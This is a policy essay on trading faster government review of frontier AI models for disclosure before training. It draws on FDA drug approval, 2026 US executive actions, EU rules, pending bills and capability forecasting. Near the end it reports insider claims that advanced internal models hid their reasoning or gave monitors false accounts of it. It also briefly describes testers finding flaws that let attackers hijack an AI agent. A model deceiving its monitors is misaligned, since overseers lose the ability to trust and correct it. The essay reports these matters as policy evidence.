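# Faster review in return for early disclosure: does the trade make AI safer?

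## The proposed bargain and how approval works

Under the proposed arrangement, an AI developer tells a government regulator about a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time) before training it. In exchange, the regulator promises a faster review of the finished model before the public can use it. The arrangement is voluntary, but a developer that chooses not to disclose its plans early waits longer for the review.

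Suppose that every frontier model must pass a government examination before release, which ordinarily takes 60 days. In January, before a training run that will last until summer, one developer files a plan covering the computing power and data it will use, the abilities it expects the model to have, and the tests and safeguards it intends to apply. Because it filed early, it gets a decision 30 days after the model is ready. A rival that filed nothing waits the full 60. These figures are invented, and no regulator is known to offer exactly this trade. Under such a trade, the regulator would have 30 fewer days to examine the finished model, but its staff would have several months to learn what is coming and prepare for it. The developer would be able to launch earlier. The public would benefit only if the early information prevented more harm than the extra 30 days of examination would have.

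The trade also works only if there is a wait to shorten, and the United States imposes none on AI. An executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary government access and disclaims any licensing requirement. Most of the evidence therefore has to come by analogy from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run expedited programs since the late 1980s.

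### From training plan to release

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. In the main training run, thousands of chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. This is the expensive part. By 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models. Shorter rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Company staff and invited outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, and employees often use it inside the company before release. The company then releases it, either as an online service or as a file of weights that anyone can download.

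Pre-training disclosure happens before the main training run, and pre-release review happens several months later, between testing and release. Engineers call the main training run itself "pretraining", but "pre-training" disclosure here means disclosure before that run. Because the model does not exist yet, the developer can disclose only intentions and forecasts.

The stages also overlap more than the list suggests, because developers test saved copies during training and keep changing models after release. A release review could come too late to catch two dangers: employees may already be using a hazardous model internally, and a thief who copies the weights has, in effect, the whole model without the cost of training it. Partly for that reason, *Certified Safe* proposes a gate before training. To get a training authorisation, a developer would supply model details, a timeline, estimates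 of how abilities will grow and proof of agreed security measures. The regulator and developer would then draw up the release requirements together during training. The bargain keeps this design's early filing and later examination but makes filing voluntary.

### Four rewards that go by the name of speed

"Faster review" can mean at least four things, and proposals often run them together.

When a developer moves to the front of the queue, the regulator starts reviewing its file at once. If an ordinary 60-day wait consists of 40 days in the queue and 20 days of review, that developer can have its answer on day 20. The review can be just as thorough, but other applicants wait longer unless the regulator hires more people.

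A shorter deadline requires the regulator to decide by a certain date, even if the review is unfinished. Reviewers may fit the same checks into 30 days if they have extra staff or have already prepared tests using the early disclosure. Otherwise, some checks will not get done.

Under a lower standard of evidence, the regulator might accept a written test of the model's knowledge of dangerous biology instead of a slower experiment on whether the model helps novices do laboratory work. An exemption removes the review altogether, perhaps for later versions of a model that has already passed. Both reduce scrutiny by design, so adding staff would not restore it.

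### How the FDA decides on drugs and devices

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. A firm must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The veto in turn leads firms to test more than they otherwise would, and to follow the regulator's testing requirements more closely, because the results determine whether they can sell. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this model would work for frontier AI without changes.

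American drug approval has had review deadlines from the start. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. Its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse one, as *Certified Safe* recounts. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

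A company must file an "investigational new drug" application before it gives a new drug to people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the application contains animal data, manufacturing information and the protocols of the planned trials. The agency has 30 days to examine it and can order a hold. This filing is the closest counterpart in medicine to pre-training disclosure, since it precedes the risky activity and describes what the company means to do. The two differ in that the drug filing is compulsory, the FDA can stop the trial, and the company already has laboratory results on the actual molecule.

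Human trials then run in phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, to find what doses the body tolerates. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts as long as two years. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and supplies most of the safety data and the main test of whether the drug works. According to the FDA, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass Phase 3. Together, these rates leave six or seven of every hundred drugs, so most of the filtering happens before the agency receives an application to sell the drug.

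Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that none of 3,000 participants will have it. This is why there are further studies after approval, known as Phase 4, and monitoring of drugs in use.

The number of large trials a company needs is unsettled. The FDA's guide calls for two. BioPharma Dive reported that the agency's leaders made one trial the default in February 2026, while reserving the right to ask for two. But according to the RAPS headline *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, the agency's later acting head has retreated from policies set by the former commissioner, Marty Makary, and it is unclear whether the one-trial default still applies.

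The application to sell the drug contains every study the company has done, with all the data and the proposed labelling. The FDA's *Step 4* describes how physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their own part, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official decides. Under the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a set of commitments tied to the fees that companies pay, the agency aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six, though the decision may be a refusal. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock starts only after a 60-day filing period, so the targets are about twelve and eight months from submission. A major addition to the file can add three months. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*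 (2020), a study by Congress's audit office, found that review times largely follow these targets.

FDA reviewers spend their six or ten months checking evidence that took the company years to gather. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of the system lies in those experiments, not in the agency's decision. In a 30-day review of an AI model, the government might have to do much of the testing itself. This difference affects any lesson drawn from drug deadlines, because shortening a model review could cut into the experiments, while shortening a drug review reduces the time for reading their results.

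Medical devices reach the market by two main routes. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices such as replacement heart valves, requires the maker to present scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. The other route, called 510(k) after a section of the federal statute, requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. The AI version of this second route would clear a new model because it resembled one the regulator had already examined. Many simple devices, such as elastic bandages, are exempt from both requirements.

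The expedited drug programmes have confusingly similar names, so the table describes each in a sentence. The description of the voucher follows McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026), and the others follow Woodcock and Marks's *Delivering Promising New Medicines Without Sacrificing Safety and Efficacy*.

| Programme | What it does | What changes |
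|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Gives early help to a drug for a serious condition when laboratory, animal or human data suggest it could meet an unmet need. | Attention during development |
| Breakthrough therapy | Gives more intensive help when early human evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatment. | Attention during development |
| Regenerative medicine advanced therapy | Extends similar help to cell, gene and related therapies with promising early clinical evidence. | Attention during development |
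| Priority review | Sets a six-month target in place of ten, chiefly for drugs that would be a significant improvement for a serious condition. | Deadline and staffing |
| Accelerated approval | Permits sale on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, provided that later trials confirm a real benefit. | Evidence at the time of sale |
| National priority voucher | Sets a target of one to two months for products that fit one of five national priorities, such as affordability. | Deadline and staffing |

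Woodcock and Marks, who were running the FDA's drug and biologics centres when they wrote, insist that all five of the programmes set up by Congress apply the same legal standard. That is easy to accept for the first four rows of the table, where the differences are in time and effort. Accelerated approval may meet the same legal standard, but the agency knows less when the drug goes on sale, because a surrogate endpoint need only be reasonably likely to predict benefit and the company must provide the rest of the proof afterwards. For the purposes of the bargain, it belongs with the lower standards of evidence. It is also rarer than press coverage suggests. Of 367 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 through 2018, 200 used some expedited programme and only 44 used accelerated approval.

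The voucher is the closest example of a bare promise of speed, and its history gives reason for caution about such promises. Twelve of the 22 drugs with vouchers have won approval, several at least eight months sooner than usual. But the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the programme, though the health department denies this. A developer that disclosed its plans a year before release would be relying on the regulator to keep its promise for at least that long.

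### Four measures of a safer outcome

Here, "AI safety outcomes" means dangerous flaws caught before release, harm after release, the time it takes to correct a flaw, and what the regulator learns.

Flaws caught before release are the most direct product of a review, but their count is the easiest measure to misread, because a rise may mean sharper reviewers or worse models. The public cares about harm after release, but measured harm depends on how many people use a model and how hard anyone looks for problems, as well as on the model itself. The time until correction runs from release to when a fix, restriction or withdrawal takes effect. It deserves separate attention because regulators lose leverage once a product is on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that the FDA's ability to act, and its record of doing so successfully, drop significantly after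 a product enters the market.

Much of the case for early disclosure rests on the fourth measure, what the regulator learns, though it seems less concrete than the others. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that much of what is known about how drugs work comes from research the FDA required before companies could sell them. Such learning is useful only if it carries over from one product to the next. Carpenter and Ezell point out that records from thousands of patients who take the same molecule can be pooled, whereas developers and customers alter AI models so freely that a finding about one version may not hold for another.

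The measures can move in opposite directions. A regulator that reads training plans for a year may learn a great deal, but if its final review is cut from 60 days to 30, it may still miss a flaw that the longer review would have found.

### Why fast-lane products differ to begin with

Regulators do not choose products for faster review at random. Simply counting whether those products caused more problems than others is therefore a misleading way to judge the effect of faster review.

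Drugs are selected for faster review in two ways, which bias the count differently. The FDA's *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014) reserves the agency's four programmes mainly for serious illnesses, for which patients and doctors will generally accept greater risks and side effects. Such drugs would probably show more safety problems even if the agency reviewed them slowly. Selection also favours strong applications. Under a staff procedure from the FDA (2015), a marketing application qualifies for expedited review only if it has priority status and the review team has judged that approval in the first round is likely. A high approval rate among these drugs is therefore not evidence that faster review helped them.

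Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of fast-lane drugs later receive a serious new warning, against 20 percent of other drugs. Suppose also that 28 percent of the fast-lane drugs would have received one if reviewed at the ordinary pace. Speed then caused two points of the ten-point gap, and the other eight are a selection effect, meaning they come from which drugs entered the lane. Researchers have to estimate the 28 percent because no drug goes through both reviews. They can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the type of disease. A better method is to look for cases where something unrelated to a drug's merits, such as a change in the deadline rules, altered the speed of its review.

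In a voluntary scheme for AI, each developer would decide whether to enter, which would add a selection effect that the drug figures cannot resolve. If careful developers disclosed and careless ones did not, the models that received faster review could have the better safety record even if the shorter review had made each of them slightly more dangerous.

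## What cooperation earns AI developers today

As far as the public record shows, no government had announced the full bargain by December 2026, but several rules and practices included parts of it. The table lists the closest examples, the last two of which are bills.

| Rule or practice | What the developer discloses | When | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | The model itself | Up to 30 days before release to selected partners | Confidentiality, and perhaps better standing with federal agencies |
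| CAISI testing agreements | The model itself | Before and after release | Test results and advice |
| EU notification duty | That a model has crossed, or will cross, a threshold of computing power | Within two weeks of knowing, which can be before training | Nothing, since notice is compulsory |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety plans and a report on each model | Mostly around release | An easier way to show compliance |
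| SANDBOX Act | Expected benefits and risks of an AI product | When applying for a waiver | Temporary relief from federal rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Ownership, safety plans, risk assessments and incidents | From before development until after release | Nothing, since disclosure is compulsory |

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

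The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under the White House text, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive the model early, and can help choose those partners. In exchange for access, the government accepts conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order also includes an explicit statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

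As written, then, the order delays developers who cooperate. Suppose two companies finish covered models on 1 September. One takes part, so the government may have its model until 1 October. Trusted partners get the model next, and then the public, on a date the order doesn't specify. The other company stays out and can release its model to everyone on 1 September. Under the proposed bargain, the company that stayed silent would wait longer instead.

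Any reward for cooperating has to be something other than faster review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise clients of the law firm Skadden that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. This is the lawyers' forecast of how agencies will behave, and none of these advantages is written into the order. A developer couldn't enforce them either, because the order creates no rights that can be asserted in court against the government. A promise of faster review would be just as unenforceable if it rested on an order of this kind.

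Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of access, and the law firm Pillsbury observed that the final figure of 30 drew attention. The White House had nearly signed an almost identical order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The president postponed it because he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Losing 60 days matters for slow experiments, such as those that measure what people can do with a model's help. It matters less for early disclosure, because even a 90-day window would probably have opened after the main training run had ended.

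### Three releases that summer

The order grew out of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity, which could also help hackers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but here they ended public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

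Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had told the government beforehand about its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the government's request it gave the models only to a small group of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

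On 21 July Google announced that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

It is unclear what OpenAI gained from its openness. The company described its model in advance and still had to delay the launch by nearly two weeks, which suggests little benefit. But it avoided the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market, and its early briefing may have helped. Comparing the two companies cannot settle the question, because their models differed and Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February. The government may therefore have treated Anthropic more harshly for reasons unrelated to disclosure or safety. However, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that criticises the whole episode, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

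The Anthropic case suggests that delay can give the government leverage. The company improved its security while its models were unavailable, which was presumably costing it money every day. But the government has not published what was wrong or what changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the models became.

### The August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, but the White House declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October,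 when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The public knows about the framework mostly from people briefed at the White House. They told Axios, for its article *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that a covered model is closed-source (its weights are not available for download), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

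The most important detail for the bargain is timing. Officials at the meeting reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early-stage ones, which is the reverse of what the bargain asks for. The bargain seeks disclosure before training begins, so even early-stage models would have reached the government later than that. The government was turning down those models and offering nothing for them.

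Officials may have had sensible reasons to wait for a nearly finished model. Results from a half-trained model can be out of date within weeks, whereas a nearly finished one closely resembles what the public will use. Early copies also expose more of a company's secrets, and a small testing staff may prefer to examine each model once. But testing late means that a serious flaw is found after the developer has spent its training budget and announced, or at least planned, a launch. Some flaws are still easy to fix at that point, for example by blocking certain requests, but one that comes from the training data may not be.

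The report deserves some caution because it relies on unnamed people describing what officials encouraged at a meeting. The written framework might be more flexible. The order itself lets developers approach the government about models still in development, and Axios found that companies wanted to know early whether their models would be covered. But coverage depends on a model's measured capabilities, so before training the government could only predict whether a model would be covered.

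### Is it a licence in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in effect built a licensing system, though no single step amounts to a licence. In its account, the steps together let the president's officials set the standard for a model, decide who gets it early and determine when the public can have it, while the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to every other developer. Critics on the right had already reached the same conclusion. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and pointed to the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was more restrained, calling the order voluntary in form but noting how much machinery it sets up, including the classified tests and a government-managed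 review window.

The administration rejects this reading. The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement, and in August a White House official again described the framework as voluntary. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post in which the White House denied overseeing AI models at all. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure.

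Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a president could not lawfully impose compulsory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This protects developers less than it seems to. OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request, so there was no order for a court to strike down.

The critics seem right about the veto, but less clearly so about the rest. Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, combines a veto with required testing. In June the government stopped one company's models and delayed another's, so it had a veto in practice. But it has published no list of required tests, no standard for passing them and no route of appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

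Without such rules, there was no fixed wait for a bargain to shorten. In summer 2026 a developer might have faced no delay, a 13-day delay, or the removal of a model already on sale, and it had no public rule for predicting which. The 30 days in the order limit how long the government has access before the partners do. The order sets no deadline for a decision, although OpenAI has proposed one. A company in this position might value a firm date more than an early one. Larger companies can at least ask the officials they already meet, which is one reason Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sees the secrecy as a benefit to them.

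A longer or less predictable wait also harms the public. Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. If so, a well-designed fast lane would bring the public some benefit.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

Developers also cooperate, in an older and more routine way, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave its testers access to major new models before and after public release. In return, the developers get expert testing, some of it from people who know about threats that the government does not discuss publicly. They do not get a quicker release decision, because CAISI has no power to forbid a release.

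Developers can still benefit from free testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI's testers found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents could take control of the computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped the testers understand how the system worked, but they found the flaws in the version that OpenAI had already released.

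This is a single case, and OpenAI chose to publicise it. It still supports one premise of the trade, that testers who know a system in advance can examine it better later. It also shows a developer sharing information without any promise of faster review, in return for help it wanted anyway. But the testers had early access to a working product, and a training plan would have taught them much less about how that product could be attacked.

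The June order requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build the tests and the framework. It gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, only a consulting role. A developer with a good working relationship with CAISI could therefore find different officials deciding what to ask of it. Britain's AI Security Institute also runs voluntary tests of frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American one.

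### European notice before training

The European Union's AI Act has the rule closest to the bargain in timing. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties, if training it takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies have to reserve computing power for training on this scale long beforehand, so they often know early that they will cross the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run, so they may have to notify it before that run begins.

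The notice contains much less than the bargain would require. It mainly serves to establish that the model meets the threshold, though the developer may also argue that the model should not be classified as a systemic risk. The number of arithmetic operations gives the Commission only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do, and no information about whether the safeguards will work.

The developer also receives nothing in return for notification, which is a legal duty. A company that breaches its duties under this part of the Act risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe could not offer a faster review, because the Act does not require general-purpose models to be approved before they go on sale. The European rule shows that a government can obtain some information before training without offering anything in return. Any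 American bargain would have to obtain considerably more information to justify its reward.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to an exchange. Developers that choose to sign promise to follow the Code's methods for meeting the AI Act's requirements, and the Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

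The safety chapter requires a developer to send its general plan for managing serious risks, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The model report is normally due by the time the model goes on the European market, and a developer that sent a full account six months earlier would earn no additional benefit under the Code. The Code rewards commitment to a method, which the regulator can check repeatedly over several models. This may be easier to run than a scheme that rewards one early filing, since even an honest developer's filing could turn out to be wrong if it was made before training.

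### A waiver in return for a list of risks

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would offer a much larger reward. A company with an AI product could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that impede the product. The application would describe the product's expected benefits, its foreseeable risks to health, safety and consumers, and the company's plan for managing those risks. A waiver would last two years, or up to ten with renewals.

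The agency whose rule was at stake would generally have 90 days to respond, and if it did not, the White House office could treat that as no objection. A company that received a waiver would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

The bill offers a definite reward for disclosure, but that reward is an exemption rather than a faster review. It also concerns products that federal regulations already cover, such as those in medicine or finance. A developer planning a training run faces no compulsory review, so it would have little to seek relief from. An overworked agency might also fail to object simply because it had not finished reading the disclosure.

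### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would make disclosure compulsory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places heavier duties on larger companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model before or at release. Large developers would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they followed it. The very largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation as well, to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate.

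The bill does require one filing before development. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement, which the company renews yearly, covers only the company's identity, offices, major owners and contact people. It contains nothing about the model, its planned abilities or its safeguards, and a regulator could not learn from it that a training run was about to start.

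More useful early information would come from other duties. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The outside assessors would have access to records and systems on request, and would report at least every six months. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal about a model before its release without offering a shorter review in return, though the assessor would probably know more than the regulator.

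The text contains one small trade. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may delay publishing its report on the model if it sends the report to the government by the time of deployment. This resembles the exchange of faster review for early disclosure, but the reward is delayed publication, and the government receives the information long after training.

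Neither the summary nor these disclosure provisions offer a faster review for early notice, because the bill does not make release depend on approval. The secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through such an order, so a written procedure, a hearing and a right to go to court would replace at least some of the improvisation of June 2026. Most models would never face an order, so their developers would have no wait to shorten by disclosing early.

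Faster reviews also depend on having enough reviewers. A June discussion draft that preceded the bill would have let CAISI hire technical experts at more than the usual federal pay, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That authority would speed up reviews more than a deadline alone.

A draft under negotiation in the Senate goes further than the House bill by letting the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The blocking power could create the wait that the bargain depends on if the government had to examine every frontier model before deciding whether to block it. If officials used the power only in exceptional cases, it would work much like the House bill's emergency orders. None of the reported terms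 rewards early disclosure.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Anthropic's proposals also don't offer faster review in return for early disclosure. Its July 2025 transparency framework would require the largest developers to publish their safety practices and a summary of each model's tests at release, but releases wouldn't need government approval. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An ordinary release would therefore face no delay that a developer could shorten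 by filing early.

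## What a developer can disclose before training, and what it is worth

Before training, a developer can disclose only plans and forecasts, and a regulator could rely far more on the plans.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with governments what they could not safely publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things a company could disclose before a training run starts. The table gives the main use of each.

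| What the developer discloses | What a regulator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Have testers free when the model is ready |
| Computing power | See whether the model will cross a legal threshold |
| Training data, such as biological sequences | Judge whether the model could learn dangerous biology |
| Expected abilities and risks | Prepare for particular dangers |
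| Monitoring during training, and the risk limits for continuing | Check that the company is watching for surprises |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Know who is responsible, and help guard the site |
| Security measures | See where the company needs help against theft |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Check later whether the promised tests took place |

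Belfield argues that reporting all this would add little work, because no company starts such an expensive run without planning it. The developer decides or controls everything in the table except the model's abilities, which it can only predict. Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible, but suggests a rough check of whether the dates, computing power, amount of data and expected abilities fit together. A company that reported an enormous run but predicted a modest model would need to explain the mismatch.

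*Certified Safe* proposes a training authorisation that would require more detail, including the model's full design and where the company plans to deploy it. The developer would have to forecast the model's scores on ability tests at several points during training, with a tolerance range for each. Suppose, with invented figures, that it predicts 40 percent on a hacking test halfway through, give or take five points, and the copy saved at that point scores 55. The developer would have to revise its later predictions, and strengthen security if it now expected a much more capable model. The regulator could halt the run in an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best in the world a third of the way through training.

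Under those rules the developer has a reason to predict honestly. If it predicts too high, it pays for safeguards it doesn't need, and if it predicts too low, it risks a pause. Under the voluntary bargain a low prediction would be safer for the developer, because a regulator with no authority over training could only withdraw the promise of a faster review.

### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

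To forecast how a large model will perform, developers train a series of small models, each with more computing power than the last, and measure how badly each one predicts text it has not seen. This error falls along a fairly smooth curve, which developers can extend to the size of the planned run. Turning the predicted error into a score on a particular task is harder. In the best case, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), the score y follows the formula y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where x is the error and developers fit the constants a, b and c to the small models' results.

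Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement, the best case, on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the rest, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Sudden improvement is the worrying case for safety. On a multiple-choice test with four options, every small model may score about 25 percent, the same as guessing, and a developer cannot tell from those results how large a model must be before it starts to succeed.

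Forecasting methods are improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper from January 2026, describes a neural network that predicted models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percent, against 3.6 percent for an older method. But the network extrapolates from a model's scores earlier in training, so it would be more useful for updating a forecast during a run than for making one beforehand.

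These studies mostly concern ordinary tests, such as those of reading or common sense. There is less evidence on dangerous abilities, and it includes both overestimates and underestimates.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do at hacking. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used models' release dates to predict their general ability, and general ability to predict their scores on particular tests. It predicted that the best systems would score 66 percent by January 2026 on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. In a separate survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62 percent. The actual figure was 82 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The same respondents came within a point of the right answer on a hard mathematics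 test, so they were not bad forecasters in general. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, so part of the error came from misjudging what companies would report rather than what their systems could do.

The survey also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and the company did raise it. One event at 30 percent is weak evidence of a bad forecast, but virology provides a stronger example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants in its study expected AI to match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model could already do this. A model released in February 2024 had beaten the median expert on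 the same test, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, but more than a year passed before anyone published the comparison. A forecaster in that period would have started with the wrong idea of what existing models could do.

Forecasters made the opposite error about practical laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters had predicted 27 percent of the novices with AI would finish all three tasks. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the forecasters, the virologists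 made the least accurate predictions.

These forecasters were all outsiders predicting the progress of the whole field. A developer that has its own small models and knows its training plan may do better, although it also has more to gain from a reassuring answer. For now, it seems unwise to let a forecast of low danger justify a lighter review.

Behaviour is probably harder to forecast than ability. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites insiders who say the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. If small models never do this, a developer has no measurements to extrapolate from.

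### Abilities added after the main run

Even a perfect forecast of the model produced by the main training run would miss much of what people can eventually do with it, because the developer trains it further afterward. Some of this training uses trial and error with rewards for success, a method that Mills describes as one source of the recent rapid gains.

Tools add more capability. Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33 percent of a set of real software problems. The best public system using the same model solved 62 percent, with no change to the model's main training run.

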